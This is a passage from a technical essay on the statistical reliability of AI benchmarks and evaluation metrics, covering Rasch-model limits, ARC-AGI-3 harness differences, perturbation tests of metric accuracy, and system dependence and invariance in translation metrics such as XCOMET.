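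A perfect score is the extreme case, because the Rasch model then has no finite best estimate of ability. A higher ability always fits the data better, so the score gives only a lower limit. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly probably has at least a 97% chance of getting each one right, but the benchmark can't show how much higher that chance is. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more near the top. If two of the 100 keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 98, and one that scores 100 has reproduced the mistakes, perhaps because it saw the key in training. Standard errors don't account for these mistakes because they are systematic.

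Weak models pose a similar problem, and guessing makes it worse. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that can solve 10% of them and guesses the rest will get 32.5% right, but a correct answer is usually luck. Let c be the chance of guessing correctly. The information from each question is then

((P − c)/(1 − c))² × (1 − P)/P

If a model has a 25% chance of guessing each answer correctly (c = 0.25) and gets 32.5% of questions right (P = 0.325), each question provides 0.021 units of information, and a 100-question test measures the model's ability with a standard error of 0.69 logits. If guessing were impossible, the same model would score 10%, and the standard error would be 0.33 logits. A benchmark that distinguishes large models well may therefore be nearly useless for small ones, which is a problem for developers who use small, cheap models to choose a training method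 for a large one.

### Difficulty estimates come from earlier models

The questions in a real benchmark vary in difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates how hard each one is by fitting an item response model to the answers of existing language models. It then tests a new model adaptively, moving to harder questions if the model does well. The method suits evaluation during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, because a model's ability changes so much over that period that a fixed set of questions might be too hard at the start and too easy at the end.

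Adaptive testing selects the most informative questions for each model, but it relies on difficulty estimates that depend on which models supplied the answers. If none of the earlier models solved certain questions, those questions have identical response records and can't be ranked by difficulty. A new model that is better than all its predecessors will quickly be given these questions, so the test loses precision at the ability level the developer needs to measure. For example, two new models that each solve 10 of 20 such questions will get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved the 10 hardest.

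This does not cap the estimate, since a new model can still get a higher ability score than any earlier one. But *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* recommends regularly updating the item response model with answers from newer models. The standard errors of these estimates should also be read with some caution. Lee and Harris point out that item response theory usually treats the questions as fixed and their difficulties as known. It therefore tends to give higher reliability figures than classical methods, which allow for the possibility that other questions would have produced different scores.

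### When two benchmarks disagree

Researchers often check a new benchmark by correlating its scores with those of an established one. The correlation depends on which models they include, because strong models tend to be close together in ability and an easy benchmark measures their abilities with large errors.

The Rasch model can show the size of each effect. Suppose two 100-question benchmarks measure exactly the same ability. If the models tested have abilities with a standard deviation of 1 logit, centred where the questions are most informative, their scores on the two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.95. If the standard deviation were 0.3 logits, the correlation would fall to 0.69. If those similar models also averaged about 98% on both benchmarks, it would fall to about 0.15. A researcher who saw that last figure might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks measure different skills.

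The correlation between two benchmarks with independent errors cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, a nearly saturated benchmark with a reliability of 0.15 and a harder one with a reliability of 0.69 would correlate at no more than 0.32, even if they measured the same ability. The low correlation would be little evidence of whether the harder benchmark is a good one.

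Benchmarks disagree about how the leading models of November 2026 compare. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that the two tie at 62 if Fable runs at a lower reasoning setting. They also tie on the research group Epoch AI's index, while Astra is well ahead on another benchmark, GDPx.

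Some of this disagreement is probably real, since Astra's gains on GDPx were mostly in science-heavy fields. The rest could come from random error or the choice of settings, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the headline scores alone. Adding much weaker models to the comparison would probably raise the correlations between the benchmarks, as outlier systems do for translation metrics, but it would not show which of the two leading models is better.

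### What the testing standards require

Educational testing has had written rules on these matters for decades. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American associations of educational researchers and psychologists have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The 2014 edition replaced the 1999 edition, and the three organisations made it free to read in 2021. Lee and Harris treated it as current in 2025, and NCME's page on the Standards lists no successor.

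Under Standard 2.14, test publishers should report conditional standard errors at several score levels when possible, unless they have evidence that the error is constant. If a test has a pass mark, they should report the error near that mark. For example, suppose a developer will release an AI model only if it gets at least 90 of 100 questions right. A model with a true rate of 92% would fail this test about 18% of the time. The overall standard error might be much larger or smaller than the error at 90%, so it is a poor guide to how often such mistakes will happen.

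Under Standard 2.11, publishers should estimate precision, as soon as feasible, for each relevant subgroup for which they recommend the test. According to the accompanying comment, they should report the standard error as well as the reliability coefficient, since coefficients can differ between groups merely because one group is more varied. Under Standard 2.15, if there is credible evidence that conditional errors differ between subgroups, publishers should investigate the size and effect of the difference.

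Standard 2.12 addresses tests that span several school grades. If average scores rise steadily from grade to grade, a reliability coefficient calculated over all the pupils together overstates the test's precision, so publishers should report a separate coefficient for each grade. The same advice would suit a leaderboard that covers several generations of AI models.

Standard 2.4 requires the standard error of the difference when people will use a test to compare two scores. When a test allows major variations in how it is given, Standard 2.10 calls for a separate analysis of precision for each variation, if the samples are large enough. According to the comment on Standard 2.19, a report should not state only that a test has a reliability of 0.90. It should also explain how the researchers obtained the figure, when they gave the tests and who took them.

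These rules assume large numbers of test takers. A publisher can estimate a subgroup's reliability from thousands of pupils, but a benchmark may have results from only five or ten models of similar ability. Reliability coefficients for such small groups would be very imprecise. Conditional standard errors are more practical, because a developer can estimate them for a single model from its answers to many questions and from repeated runs.

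### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score is based on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves.

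OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the harness had a large effect on the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which a summary takes the place of older material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

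ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two setups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort on a non-public set of games.

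| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The six scores cover a range of 45 points on the standard harness but only 3 with the adapter. ARC Prize gives one score for each setting and no standard error, so the size of the chance error has to be assumed. If chance alone moved each score by about 1 point, error would make up about 0.3% of the variance in the standard harness scores and about 94% of the variance in the adapter scores. The games are the same, but a developer could learn much about the effect of reasoning effort only from the standard harness scores.

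The lack of standard errors also makes the first column harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, which could be a real effect or an unlucky run. Repeating the runs would help settle this, but the six runs on the standard harness cost about $240,000 in total.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% on the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. An earlier article by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), gave Fable's score as 79%. By either figure, Fable ranks ahead of Astra under equal conditions, but comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's standard score reverses the order. Readers could easily make that mistake because TecStudio, for one, reported the 100% without mentioning the setup.

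Similar confusion arose over the earlier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, when the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own harness. Comparing that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official leaderboard would exaggerate the progress between the two models, because the difference also includes the effect of changing the harness.

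GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because the two setups measure different things. The gap is too large to be ordinary random error, and it doesn't show that the benchmark is unreliable. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that match its own products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its argument is sound for a customer who will use the model with those settings. The standard score is probably the better guide for a customer who plans to run several providers' models through one simple interface of their own.

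The same interface may still affect some models more than others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness, a drop of 48 points compared with Astra's 30. Argon may depend more on the memory that the standard harness removes. But both models score too close to the maximum with their adapters to show how far apart they are. Most of the difference between the two drops therefore comes from the standard scores, where Astra leads by 20 points, and part of that lead may reflect greater ability.

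With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the most these games can measure, but it may not have reached the limit of the underlying skill. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The benchmark can still separate models on the standard harness, where even Fable is about 20 points short of the maximum.

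With the adapter, two models could both score close to 100% and still differ widely in actions and cost, so these measurements may remain useful when the score no longer is. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and its run cost $17,332, compared with $23,457 with no reasoning. Developers will need harder tasks to separate such models by score. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

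## Measuring accuracy within one context

The direct way to measure an evaluation tool's accuracy in one context is to collect human ratings in that context and check the tool against them. Few developers can afford to do this for every new model. Deviyani and Diaz propose a test that needs no human ratings. They damage a copy of a system's output so that it is almost certainly worse, then count how often a metric scores the original higher.

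### How the test works

Let x be an input, such as a source sentence, y a system's output for it, y′ a damaged copy of that output, and μ the metric. For one input, local accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric prefers the original:

Acc(x) = (number of pairs with μ(x, y) > μ(x, y′)) / (number of pairs for x)

For a whole context with n inputs, it is the average of these values:

Acc = (Acc(x₁) + Acc(x₂) + … + Acc(xₙ)) / n

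Suppose a system translates two sentences and each translation has four damaged copies. If the metric scores the original translation higher than the damaged copy in three of the four pairs for the first sentence and in all four for the second, its local accuracy is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A tie counts as a failure.

Deviyani and Diaz damage translations in nine ways. For eight of them, simple programs delete a word, insert one, swap two, add a negation, remove one, or replace a pronoun, a name or some other word. For the ninth, they ask a language model, Llama 3 8B, to make the translation slightly worse. They damage speech transcripts in five ways, including misspellings that sound like the right word.

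If a test uses only one kind of damage, a metric's accuracy can be very high or very low merely because of how the metric works. A useless metric that counts words would score 100% if the only damage were deletion. It would score 0% on insertions, which make the text longer, and on swaps, which leave its length unchanged. Over all three kinds, its accuracy would be 33%. ROUGE-1, a real metric, scored 0% on swaps because it counts the single words that a text shares with a reference and ignores their order. Deviyani and Diaz therefore draw four kinds of damage at random for each translation or transcript and make one copy with each. They found that a metric's measured accuracy depended less on the choice of damage as they combined more kinds.

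Averaging over several kinds of damage reduces a blind spot's effect on the accuracy figure but doesn't remove it. If all nine kinds can be applied to every translation, one pair in nine will be a swap, and ROUGE-1 can score at most 89%. But some kinds can't be applied to every text. For example, a program can't replace a name in a sentence that has none. If only five kinds could be applied to the sentences in some domain, one pair in five would be a swap. ROUGE-1 could then score at most 80%, and would look less accurate in that domain solely because of the mix of damage.

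### Results for translation, speech and recommendations

Deviyani and Diaz tested the hypothesis that a metric's accuracy changes with the context, using a chi-squared test of whether the share of correct pairs is the same in every context. They also tested the hypothesis that the order of the metrics changes, comparing rankings with a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to changes near the top.

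For translation, they used over 150,000 outputs from 62 systems, treating each system as a context, and found support for both hypotheses. The accuracy of all 14 metrics differed significantly between systems. The metrics' ranking by accuracy also changed, and within many systems it was very different from the global ranking. Metrics built on language models still generally ranked above those that match words, and most changes in ranking were between metrics of similar design. Nine of the 14 are variants of three metrics, so some of these changes would hardly matter to a user.

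The results were similar for 21 algorithms that recommend films, where the damage consisted of swapping items in a ranked list. The metrics' accuracy in detecting damage varied widely between algorithms. It was highest for lists from the best algorithm and lowest for random lists. The metrics tended to rank similarly on similar algorithms, so a developer might be able to reuse a metric on a similar algorithm without testing it again.

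The speech recognition results supported only the first hypothesis. The accuracy of all five metrics varied significantly across 73 speakers, but their ranking hardly changed. Deviyani and Diaz's explanation is that a recording usually has one correct transcript, so every metric measures departures from it in much the same way. A sentence can have many good translations, so translation metrics can differ more in which ones they score highly.

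Their explanation is plausible, but the study's speech results need some caution. Word information lost is one minus word information preserved, so these two speech metrics must order any two transcripts the same way. Yet their chi-squared statistics are 1,328 and 3,956. The difference may come from an error or from handling ties differently for each metric.

### How much accuracy varied

A chi-squared test can detect very small differences when there are hundreds of thousands of pairs. Cramér's V is a better guide to the size of these differences. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it equals √(χ²/N), where N is the number of pairs. Multiplying V by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the metric's overall accuracy, gives the standard deviation of its local accuracies.

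Four copies of 150,000 translations make about 600,000 pairs. The table uses that figure and, for illustration, an assumed overall accuracy of 90% for each metric. BLEURT, like COMET, is a metric trained on human ratings.

| Metric | χ² | Cramér's V | Standard deviation across systems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 703 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| chrF | 2,822 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| BLEU | 3,529 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
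| BERTScore | 5,485 | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| BLEURT | 19,875 | 0.18 | 5.5 |

All five results are statistically significant, but COMET's accuracy hardly varied between systems. The standard deviation can't be above 1.7 points, whatever COMET's overall accuracy, because √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5. Overall accuracy on this test is therefore a fair guide to COMET's accuracy on most of the systems, but a much poorer guide to BLEURT's.

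The standard deviation can be small even when accuracy is much worse on one system. If all of COMET's variation came from one of the 62 systems, its accuracy on that system would differ from its accuracy on the others by about 8 points.

### What the damage does

The test assumes that damage makes the copy worse, but sometimes it doesn't. In one of Deviyani and Diaz's examples, the original sentence is "John said he did not like the cake she baked". The language model's version is "John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made", which is about as good. The test would count a metric as wrong for correctly scoring the two equally.

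This problem is probably worse for poor translations. For English to German, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the human rating of the original translation. Metrics may be bad at judging poor translations, or poor translations may be hard to make worse, because a random edit may hit a word that was already wrong. Suppose the edits worsen 99% of good translations but only 85% of bad ones, and improve the rest. Even a perfect metric would score 99% on the good translations and 85% on the bad ones. Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge this difficulty, but they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

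*MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tests whether metrics detect errors that span several sentences, such as a story that shifts between past tenses. A language model changed the tenses in translations by a strong system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a weaker one, Aya 23. Each altered sentence was supposed to remain acceptable on its own. When checked by hand, 94% of Gemini's altered sentences did, but only 54% of Aya's. The same procedure therefore produced a different kind of error in each system's output, and a metric could easily score differently on the two for that reason alone.

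The tests also included a harmless edit, which split a long sentence into two correct ones. When scoring one sentence at a time, BLEU, chrF and BERTScore gave the unsplit version a higher score in 95% to 97% of documents. A metric can therefore do well on tests that use damaged text partly by penalising any change. Every such test should include harmless edits to detect this.

A metric can also reach high accuracy without detecting the error it is being tested on. Dahan and colleagues replaced repeated words with synonyms, which makes a document less consistent but should leave each sentence acceptable. A metric that scores one sentence at a time should do no better than chance, but the metrics that match text against a reference reached about 80% accuracy. The original wording appeared in the human reference in 56% of cases and the replacement in under 5%, so these metrics were rewarding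 overlap with the reference and could not detect the inconsistency.

A metric's accuracy also depends on how much text it scores at once. Nearly all the metrics caught missing, repeated or shuffled sentences at least 90% of the time when they scored sentences separately, but accuracy fell as more good text diluted the error. GEMBA-MQM, a language-model judge, detected missing sentences in about 90% of documents when it scored sentences separately and in 75% when it scored nine at a time. Dahan and colleagues recommend scoring about three sentences together, although none of the metrics reliably judged the coherence of a document. Reviewers of translations for *Omnilingual MT* (2026) likewise found that metrics miss paragraph-level problems, as well as errors of formality.

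Even when the damage is realistic, testing a metric on deliberately damaged translations differs from how developers use it. They seldom need to compare a translation with a copy that lacks a word. They usually compare two different translations, each with its own strengths, and a strong system is unlikely to make the kind of mistake that a random edit produces. Using real output from weak systems avoids part of this problem. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) used such output, mainly Japanese-to-Chinese translations, to test metrics over a wider range of quality than WMT's submissions cover.

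### Whether damaged texts rank metrics as people do

Researchers can test the usefulness of damaged texts wherever human ratings exist. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) asked language models to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked settings of seven metrics by how well the scores tracked the damage. They then ranked the same metrics by agreement with human ratings of real outputs and correlated the two rankings.

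The rankings matched closely for answers to questions in Czech, with a correlation of up to 0.96. For translation from English into Czech or Icelandic, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.51. It reached 0.95 for translation from Czech into Ukrainian, partly because ROUGE's default settings discard Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore failed in both tests, which made the rankings look more alike. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which language model damaged the text and how it was prompted.

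These experiments damaged references, whereas Deviyani and Diaz damaged system outputs, so the results don't transfer exactly. But the results are still a good reason not to choose a translation metric based on a damage test alone. Such a test is more useful for finding specific faults, such as ROUGE-1's insensitivity to word order.

### Why metrics can look both better and worse on good translations

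Deviyani and Diaz found that metrics were more accurate on good translations, yet metrics often do badly when they compare the best systems. Both findings can hold because the second comparison is harder. Damaging a good translation makes it clearly worse, but two good translations may differ very little in quality. Mathur and colleagues suspected that the weak correlations they saw among small groups of systems arose more because the systems were close in quality than because their quality was high.

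In a simple model, one metric can produce both patterns even if it is equally accurate at every level of quality. Each score is the translation's true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the metric's chance of ranking two translations correctly for some invented differences in true quality.

| Original translation | Compared with a damaged copy | Compared with a rival translation |
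|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 points apart: 99.8% | 2 points apart: 61% |
| Poor | 3 points apart: 66% | 15 points apart: 98% |

Looking only at damaged copies suggests that the metric works best on good translations, but looking only at rivals suggests the opposite.

An automatic metric can match human ratings less closely when it compares translations of the same text, especially if none has major errors. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports how well COMET's scores correlated with human ratings of English-to-German translations. The correlation was 0.58 when translations of different texts were pooled, 0.46 when only translations of the same text were compared, and 0.20 when translations with major errors were also excluded. The sample size was the same in each case, so it doesn't explain the drop. But many of the remaining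 translations had equal or nearly equal human scores, so there was little difference for the metric to predict.

Some metrics may also have real trouble with poor translations. *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) divided 3,360 translations into a better and a worse half by human rating, and measured each metric's correlation with the ratings in each half. The last column leaves out translations identical to the reference, which are easy for a metric to score correctly. The metric Meteor also accepts synonyms and paraphrases of the reference's words.

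| Metric | Worse half | Better half | Better half without exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.159 | 0.462 | 0.360 |
| chrF | 0.321 | 0.425 | 0.336 |
| Meteor | 0.313 | 0.514 | 0.420 |

BLEU was much less accurate on poor translations, while chrF was about equally accurate on both halves once exact matches were removed. One likely reason is that poor translations share few words with the reference. In one pair of translations from Turkish, the first, "And Washington also angry", was clumsy but partly understandable, and the second left several words in Turkish. People rated the second far lower, but their BLEU scores were close, at 0.07 and 0.05. Human raters were also less consistent on poor translations, so noise in their ratings probably explains part of BLEU's drop in accuracy.

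### Choosing a metric for the context

Deviyani and Diaz suggest that developers define their context, measure the local accuracy of several metrics, choose one that is accurate and stable there, and check again as the system changes. They illustrate this with an imaginary team building a translation system for a language with little data. The team uses BLEU while its translations are poor and switches to COMET when they improve. The team's findings are also invented, so the example provides no experimental support for using BLEU early and COMET later.

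Fomicheva and Specia's results are a reason not to start with BLEU, which was among the weakest metrics on poor translations. chrF takes just as little compute and did twice as well there. *Meta-Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Stemle, 2025), a study of legal translation, also found the reverse of the imagined pattern. It tested metrics on decrees from South Tyrol, an Italian province with its own official variety of German. The table shows each metric's pairwise accuracy, adjusted for ties, on translations from Italian into German. XCOMET is a larger relative of COMET that was also trained to mark errors.

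| Metric | All 1,509 translations | The 639 with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.777 | 0.509 |
| BERTScore | 0.781 | 0.527 |
| COMET | 0.670 | 0.565 |
| XCOMET | 0.508 | 0.582 |

Legal language is repetitive, and almost half of the translations were identical to the reference. BLEU always gives those a perfect score, while trained metrics may not. Among translations with mistakes, the trained metrics were better at distinguishing serious errors from mild ones. An office would choose BERTScore or BLEU to separate correct translations from faulty ones and XCOMET to find the worst faults, though even XCOMET's 0.582 is too low to rely on.

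Di Natale and colleagues also suspect that trained metrics favour the German of Germany. South Tyrol requires *Gemeindesteuer* for "municipal tax", for example, so a system that writes *kommunale Steuer* makes a legal error that a metric may fail to detect. Most metrics agreed less with the experts on faulty translations into German than on those into Italian. But mistakes in one direction may be harder to judge than mistakes in the other, so this is only suggestive evidence of bias.

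The evidence better supports being careful with COMET when a language has little data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), COMET gave its highest score to the system that was worst by every other measure, probably because COMET was trained mainly on languages with far more data. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found a milder problem with the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. Human scores for two very badly translated passages were 56.7 points below those for the rest, but COMET's were only 4.8% lower. COMET still ranked the translations fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, while BLEU gave failing scores to some nearly perfect ones. A team working on such a language would do better to check COMET on a few dozen rated translations than to wait for its translation system to reach some level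 of quality.

The kind of text matters as well. *Assessing the Role of Context in Chat Translation Evaluation* (Agrawal, Farajian and colleagues, 2024) examined conversations between customers and support staff. People found no errors in 58% of the English-to-German chat translations, compared with 46% for news. Errors in chat more often involved spelling or formality and were less often mistranslations. The paper compared seven reference-based metrics on messages translated from English, both on all translations and on only those with errors. BLEURT ranked last on all translations (a correlation of 0.37) but fourth on those with errors (0.51), while BLEU fell from fifth to last. COMET ranked first in both cases, so a developer could have picked it without knowing which one applied. Adding earlier messages from the conversation to the input helped a version of COMET that works without a reference,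 but not the version that uses one.

If the best metric depends on the text, a program might choose it automatically. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues, 2026) grouped source sentences by meaning into six clusters and learned a separate combination of metrics for each. The preferred metric varied by cluster, and was BLEU for short sentences from shops and social media, for example, and COMET for long literary passages. But the separate combinations were no more accurate than the best fixed one, a small neural network that combined the metrics' scores in the same way for every sentence. Both reached a segment-level accuracy of 0.576 on the WMT25 data, and the fixed network was slightly better at the system level, at 0.787 against 0.782.

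Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned when to rely on each metric from the pattern of their scores. So metrics can really differ in local accuracy even when switching between them isn't worthwhile. The clusters depend only on the source sentence, so every system's translation of that sentence gets the same combination of metrics. This treats all systems the same way, but it can't correct a metric that scores one system's translations too high.

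## When the same score means different things for different systems

A metric can apply one formula to every translation and still favour one system. XCOMET isn't given the name of the system that produced a text, but two systems may make different kinds of mistakes, and XCOMET may penalise one kind too lightly. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a test works equally well for different groups of people. They have two main definitions of equal treatment, and an imperfect test usually can't satisfy both if the groups differ in ability.

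### Two kinds of invariance

Let Q be the true quality of an output, M its score and S the system that produced it. Measurement invariance holds if

P(M | Q, S) = P(M | Q)

Outputs of equal quality then have the same distribution of scores, whichever system they came from. Thurstone's yardstick requirement is an early version of this idea. Predictive invariance holds if

E(Q | M, S) = E(Q | M)

Outputs with equal scores then have the same expected quality, whichever system they came from.

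A judge violates measurement invariance if it gives system A's translations five points more than equally good ones from system B. It violates predictive invariance if, among translations it scores 80, A's tend to be better than B's. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) suspect that many psychologists of the 1980s and 1990s thought the two were the same property.

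### SysDep and the XCOMET case

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, measure how far a translation metric departs from predictive invariance. They start with translations that have both a metric score and a human rating. For each system k, they fit a curve fₖ that gives the expected human rating at each metric score. They also fit a single curve f to all the systems' translations together.

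Averaging fₖ over a system's own scores gives its average human rating. Averaging f over the same scores gives the rating that a researcher would predict by assuming that one curve fits every system. The difference is the system's expected deviation:

ED(k) = average of f(m) − average of fₖ(m), over the scores m of system k

A positive expected deviation means the shared curve makes the system look better than people think it is. SysDep is the largest expected deviation minus the smallest. It is zero if the shared curve predicts every system's average correctly, and it can be zero even when the individual curves differ, if the differences cancel out.

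The main example is XCOMET on the WMT 2023 Chinese-to-English data, which has 15 systems and 1,177 rated segments for each. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an expected rating of −5.2 for one system and −10.2 for another. A major error takes 5 points off the rating, so the difference is roughly that between one major error and two.

The expected deviations ranged from −0.82 to +1.996, so SysDep, the difference between these extremes, was 2.8 points. If people rated the most overrated system 2 points below the most underrated one, the shared curve would put it 0.8 points ahead. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th of the 15 systems, although it was last by human rating.

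SysDep is the gap between the highest and lowest expected deviations, so chance makes it larger. If single human ratings differ from the shared curve's predictions with a standard deviation of 6 points, each expected deviation has a standard error of about 6/√1,177 = 0.17 with 1,177 segments per system. The gap between the highest and lowest of 15 independent values averages about 3.5 standard errors, so even a metric with no system dependence would have a SysDep of about 0.6. With 300 segments per system, it would be about 1.2. Researchers should therefore be careful when comparing SysDep between datasets of different sizes, but chance is unlikely to explain a value of 2.8.

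Von Däniken and colleagues checked for chance effects by splitting individual systems' data into halves and comparing them. Differences between systems were larger than those between halves of the same system, though the result was weaker for English to German. This control addresses sampling error, but systems' curves can also differ for another reason.

### A judge with equal error rates can have a high SysDep

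Suppose a judge marks 90% of right answers as correct and 90% of wrong answers as incorrect, whichever system wrote them. It therefore satisfies measurement invariance. System A is right 80% of the time and system B 30%, and the judge marks the same number of answers from each.

Out of 100 answers from A, 80 are right. The judge accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so an accepted answer from A has a 72/74 = 97% chance of being right. Out of 100 answers from B, 30 are right. The judge accepts 27 of the 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so an accepted answer from B has a 27/34 = 79% chance of being right.

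| | System A | System B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 74% | 34% | 54% |
| Chance of being right if accepted | 97% | 79% | 92% |
| Chance of being right if rejected | 31% | 5% | 12% |

Predictive invariance fails because B has more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake and fewer right answers for it to accept. The shared curve, in the last column, predicts that 0.74 × 0.917 + 0.26 × 0.120 = 71% of A's answers are right, which is 9 points too low. It predicts 39% for B, which is 9 points too high. SysDep is therefore about 0.18, even though the judge has the same error rates for both systems and ranks them correctly.

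The shared curve pulls every system towards the average of the pool. For a judge like this one, the expected deviation is

ED(k) = −(1 − r²) × (system k's true average − the pool's true average)

where r is the correlation between scores and true quality over the whole pool. Here r² is 0.64 and A is 25 points above the pool's average, so the deviation is −0.36 × 25 = −9 points. The formula also holds for graded scores if each score equals true quality plus an independent random error and the shared curve is a straight line.

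SysDep therefore depends on which systems a study includes. If the same judge marked two systems that were right 60% and 50% of the time, r² would still be 0.64, but SysDep would fall from 18 points to 3.6. For XCOMET, an r² of 0.45 and a gap of 5 points between the best and worst systems would produce a SysDep of 2.75 even if XCOMET treated all systems equally. Those two inputs are invented, but they show that a value of 2.8 is not in itself evidence that XCOMET treats some systems unfairly.

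Splitting one system's outputs into halves can't detect this effect, because both halves have the same average quality. An accepted answer from either half of A's outputs has a 97% chance of being right. This control can show that the differences between systems are larger than chance would produce, but those differences could still result entirely from differences in quality.

Plotting each system's expected deviation against its average human rating would be a more informative check. Under the simple model, if a metric satisfies measurement invariance, the systems fall on a downward-sloping line, with the worst systems overrated and the best underrated. A system far from the line is therefore a stronger sign of unequal treatment than a system at either end of it. Comparing systems of similar quality serves the same purpose. If two systems have the same distribution of true quality, measurement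 invariance implies predictive invariance, so a difference in quality can't explain why their curves differ.

### What a change in ranking adds

The judge in the example accepts a share of answers equal to 0.1 + 0.8 × the share that are right. A better system always has a higher expected acceptance rate, so the judge could rank two systems in the wrong order only by chance. If answers are either right or wrong and the judge does better than guessing, a reversal too large to be due to chance means the judge's error rates differ between systems.

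NLLB-Greedy's rise from 15th to 12th is therefore stronger evidence against XCOMET than the SysDep figure. In the simple model, the shared curve moves the worst system closer to the others but never past them. But translation quality is a matter of degree, so a curved score scale can also change the order.

Suppose every translation by system C has a human rating of −4. Half of system D's translations are perfect, and the other half are rated −10, for an average of −5. A metric with no random error gives 1.0 to perfect translations, 0.6 to those rated −4 and 0.4 to those rated −10. C averages 0.6 and D averages 0.7, so the metric ranks D above C even though D's average human rating is lower. The metric satisfies measurement invariance, but its scale compresses the difference between bad translations and very bad ones.

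Converting each score back to a human rating before averaging would restore the right order here, but this doesn't always work when the metric makes random errors. For example, a pass-or-fail metric might pass every perfect translation, 40% of those rated −4 and none of those rated −10. It would then pass 40% of C's translations and 50% of D's, and D would stay ahead under any conversion that rates a pass above a fail. This metric also satisfies measurement invariance.

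A reversal among graded outputs may therefore occur because one system is more consistent than the other. Researchers could check for this by comparing the spread of human ratings for the two systems. Whatever the cause, the ranking is wrong, and a buyer who relied on it would choose the worse system.

### The same conflict in psychological tests

For graded scores, the effect of average quality is known as Kelley's paradox. A high score is partly good luck, and the lower a group's average, the more of the high scores in that group come from luck. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out how much this matters for two people from different groups with the same score on a questionnaire. If the test satisfies measurement invariance and is equally reliable in both groups, the difference in their expected true levels is

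(1 − reliability) × difference between the group averages

When reliability is 0.8 and the group averages are half a standard deviation apart, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations, which Sočan considers negligible. Sočan also examined a resilience questionnaire on which people with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher. The groups' reliabilities differed slightly, at 0.79 and 0.84. There, the difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or lower out of 40.

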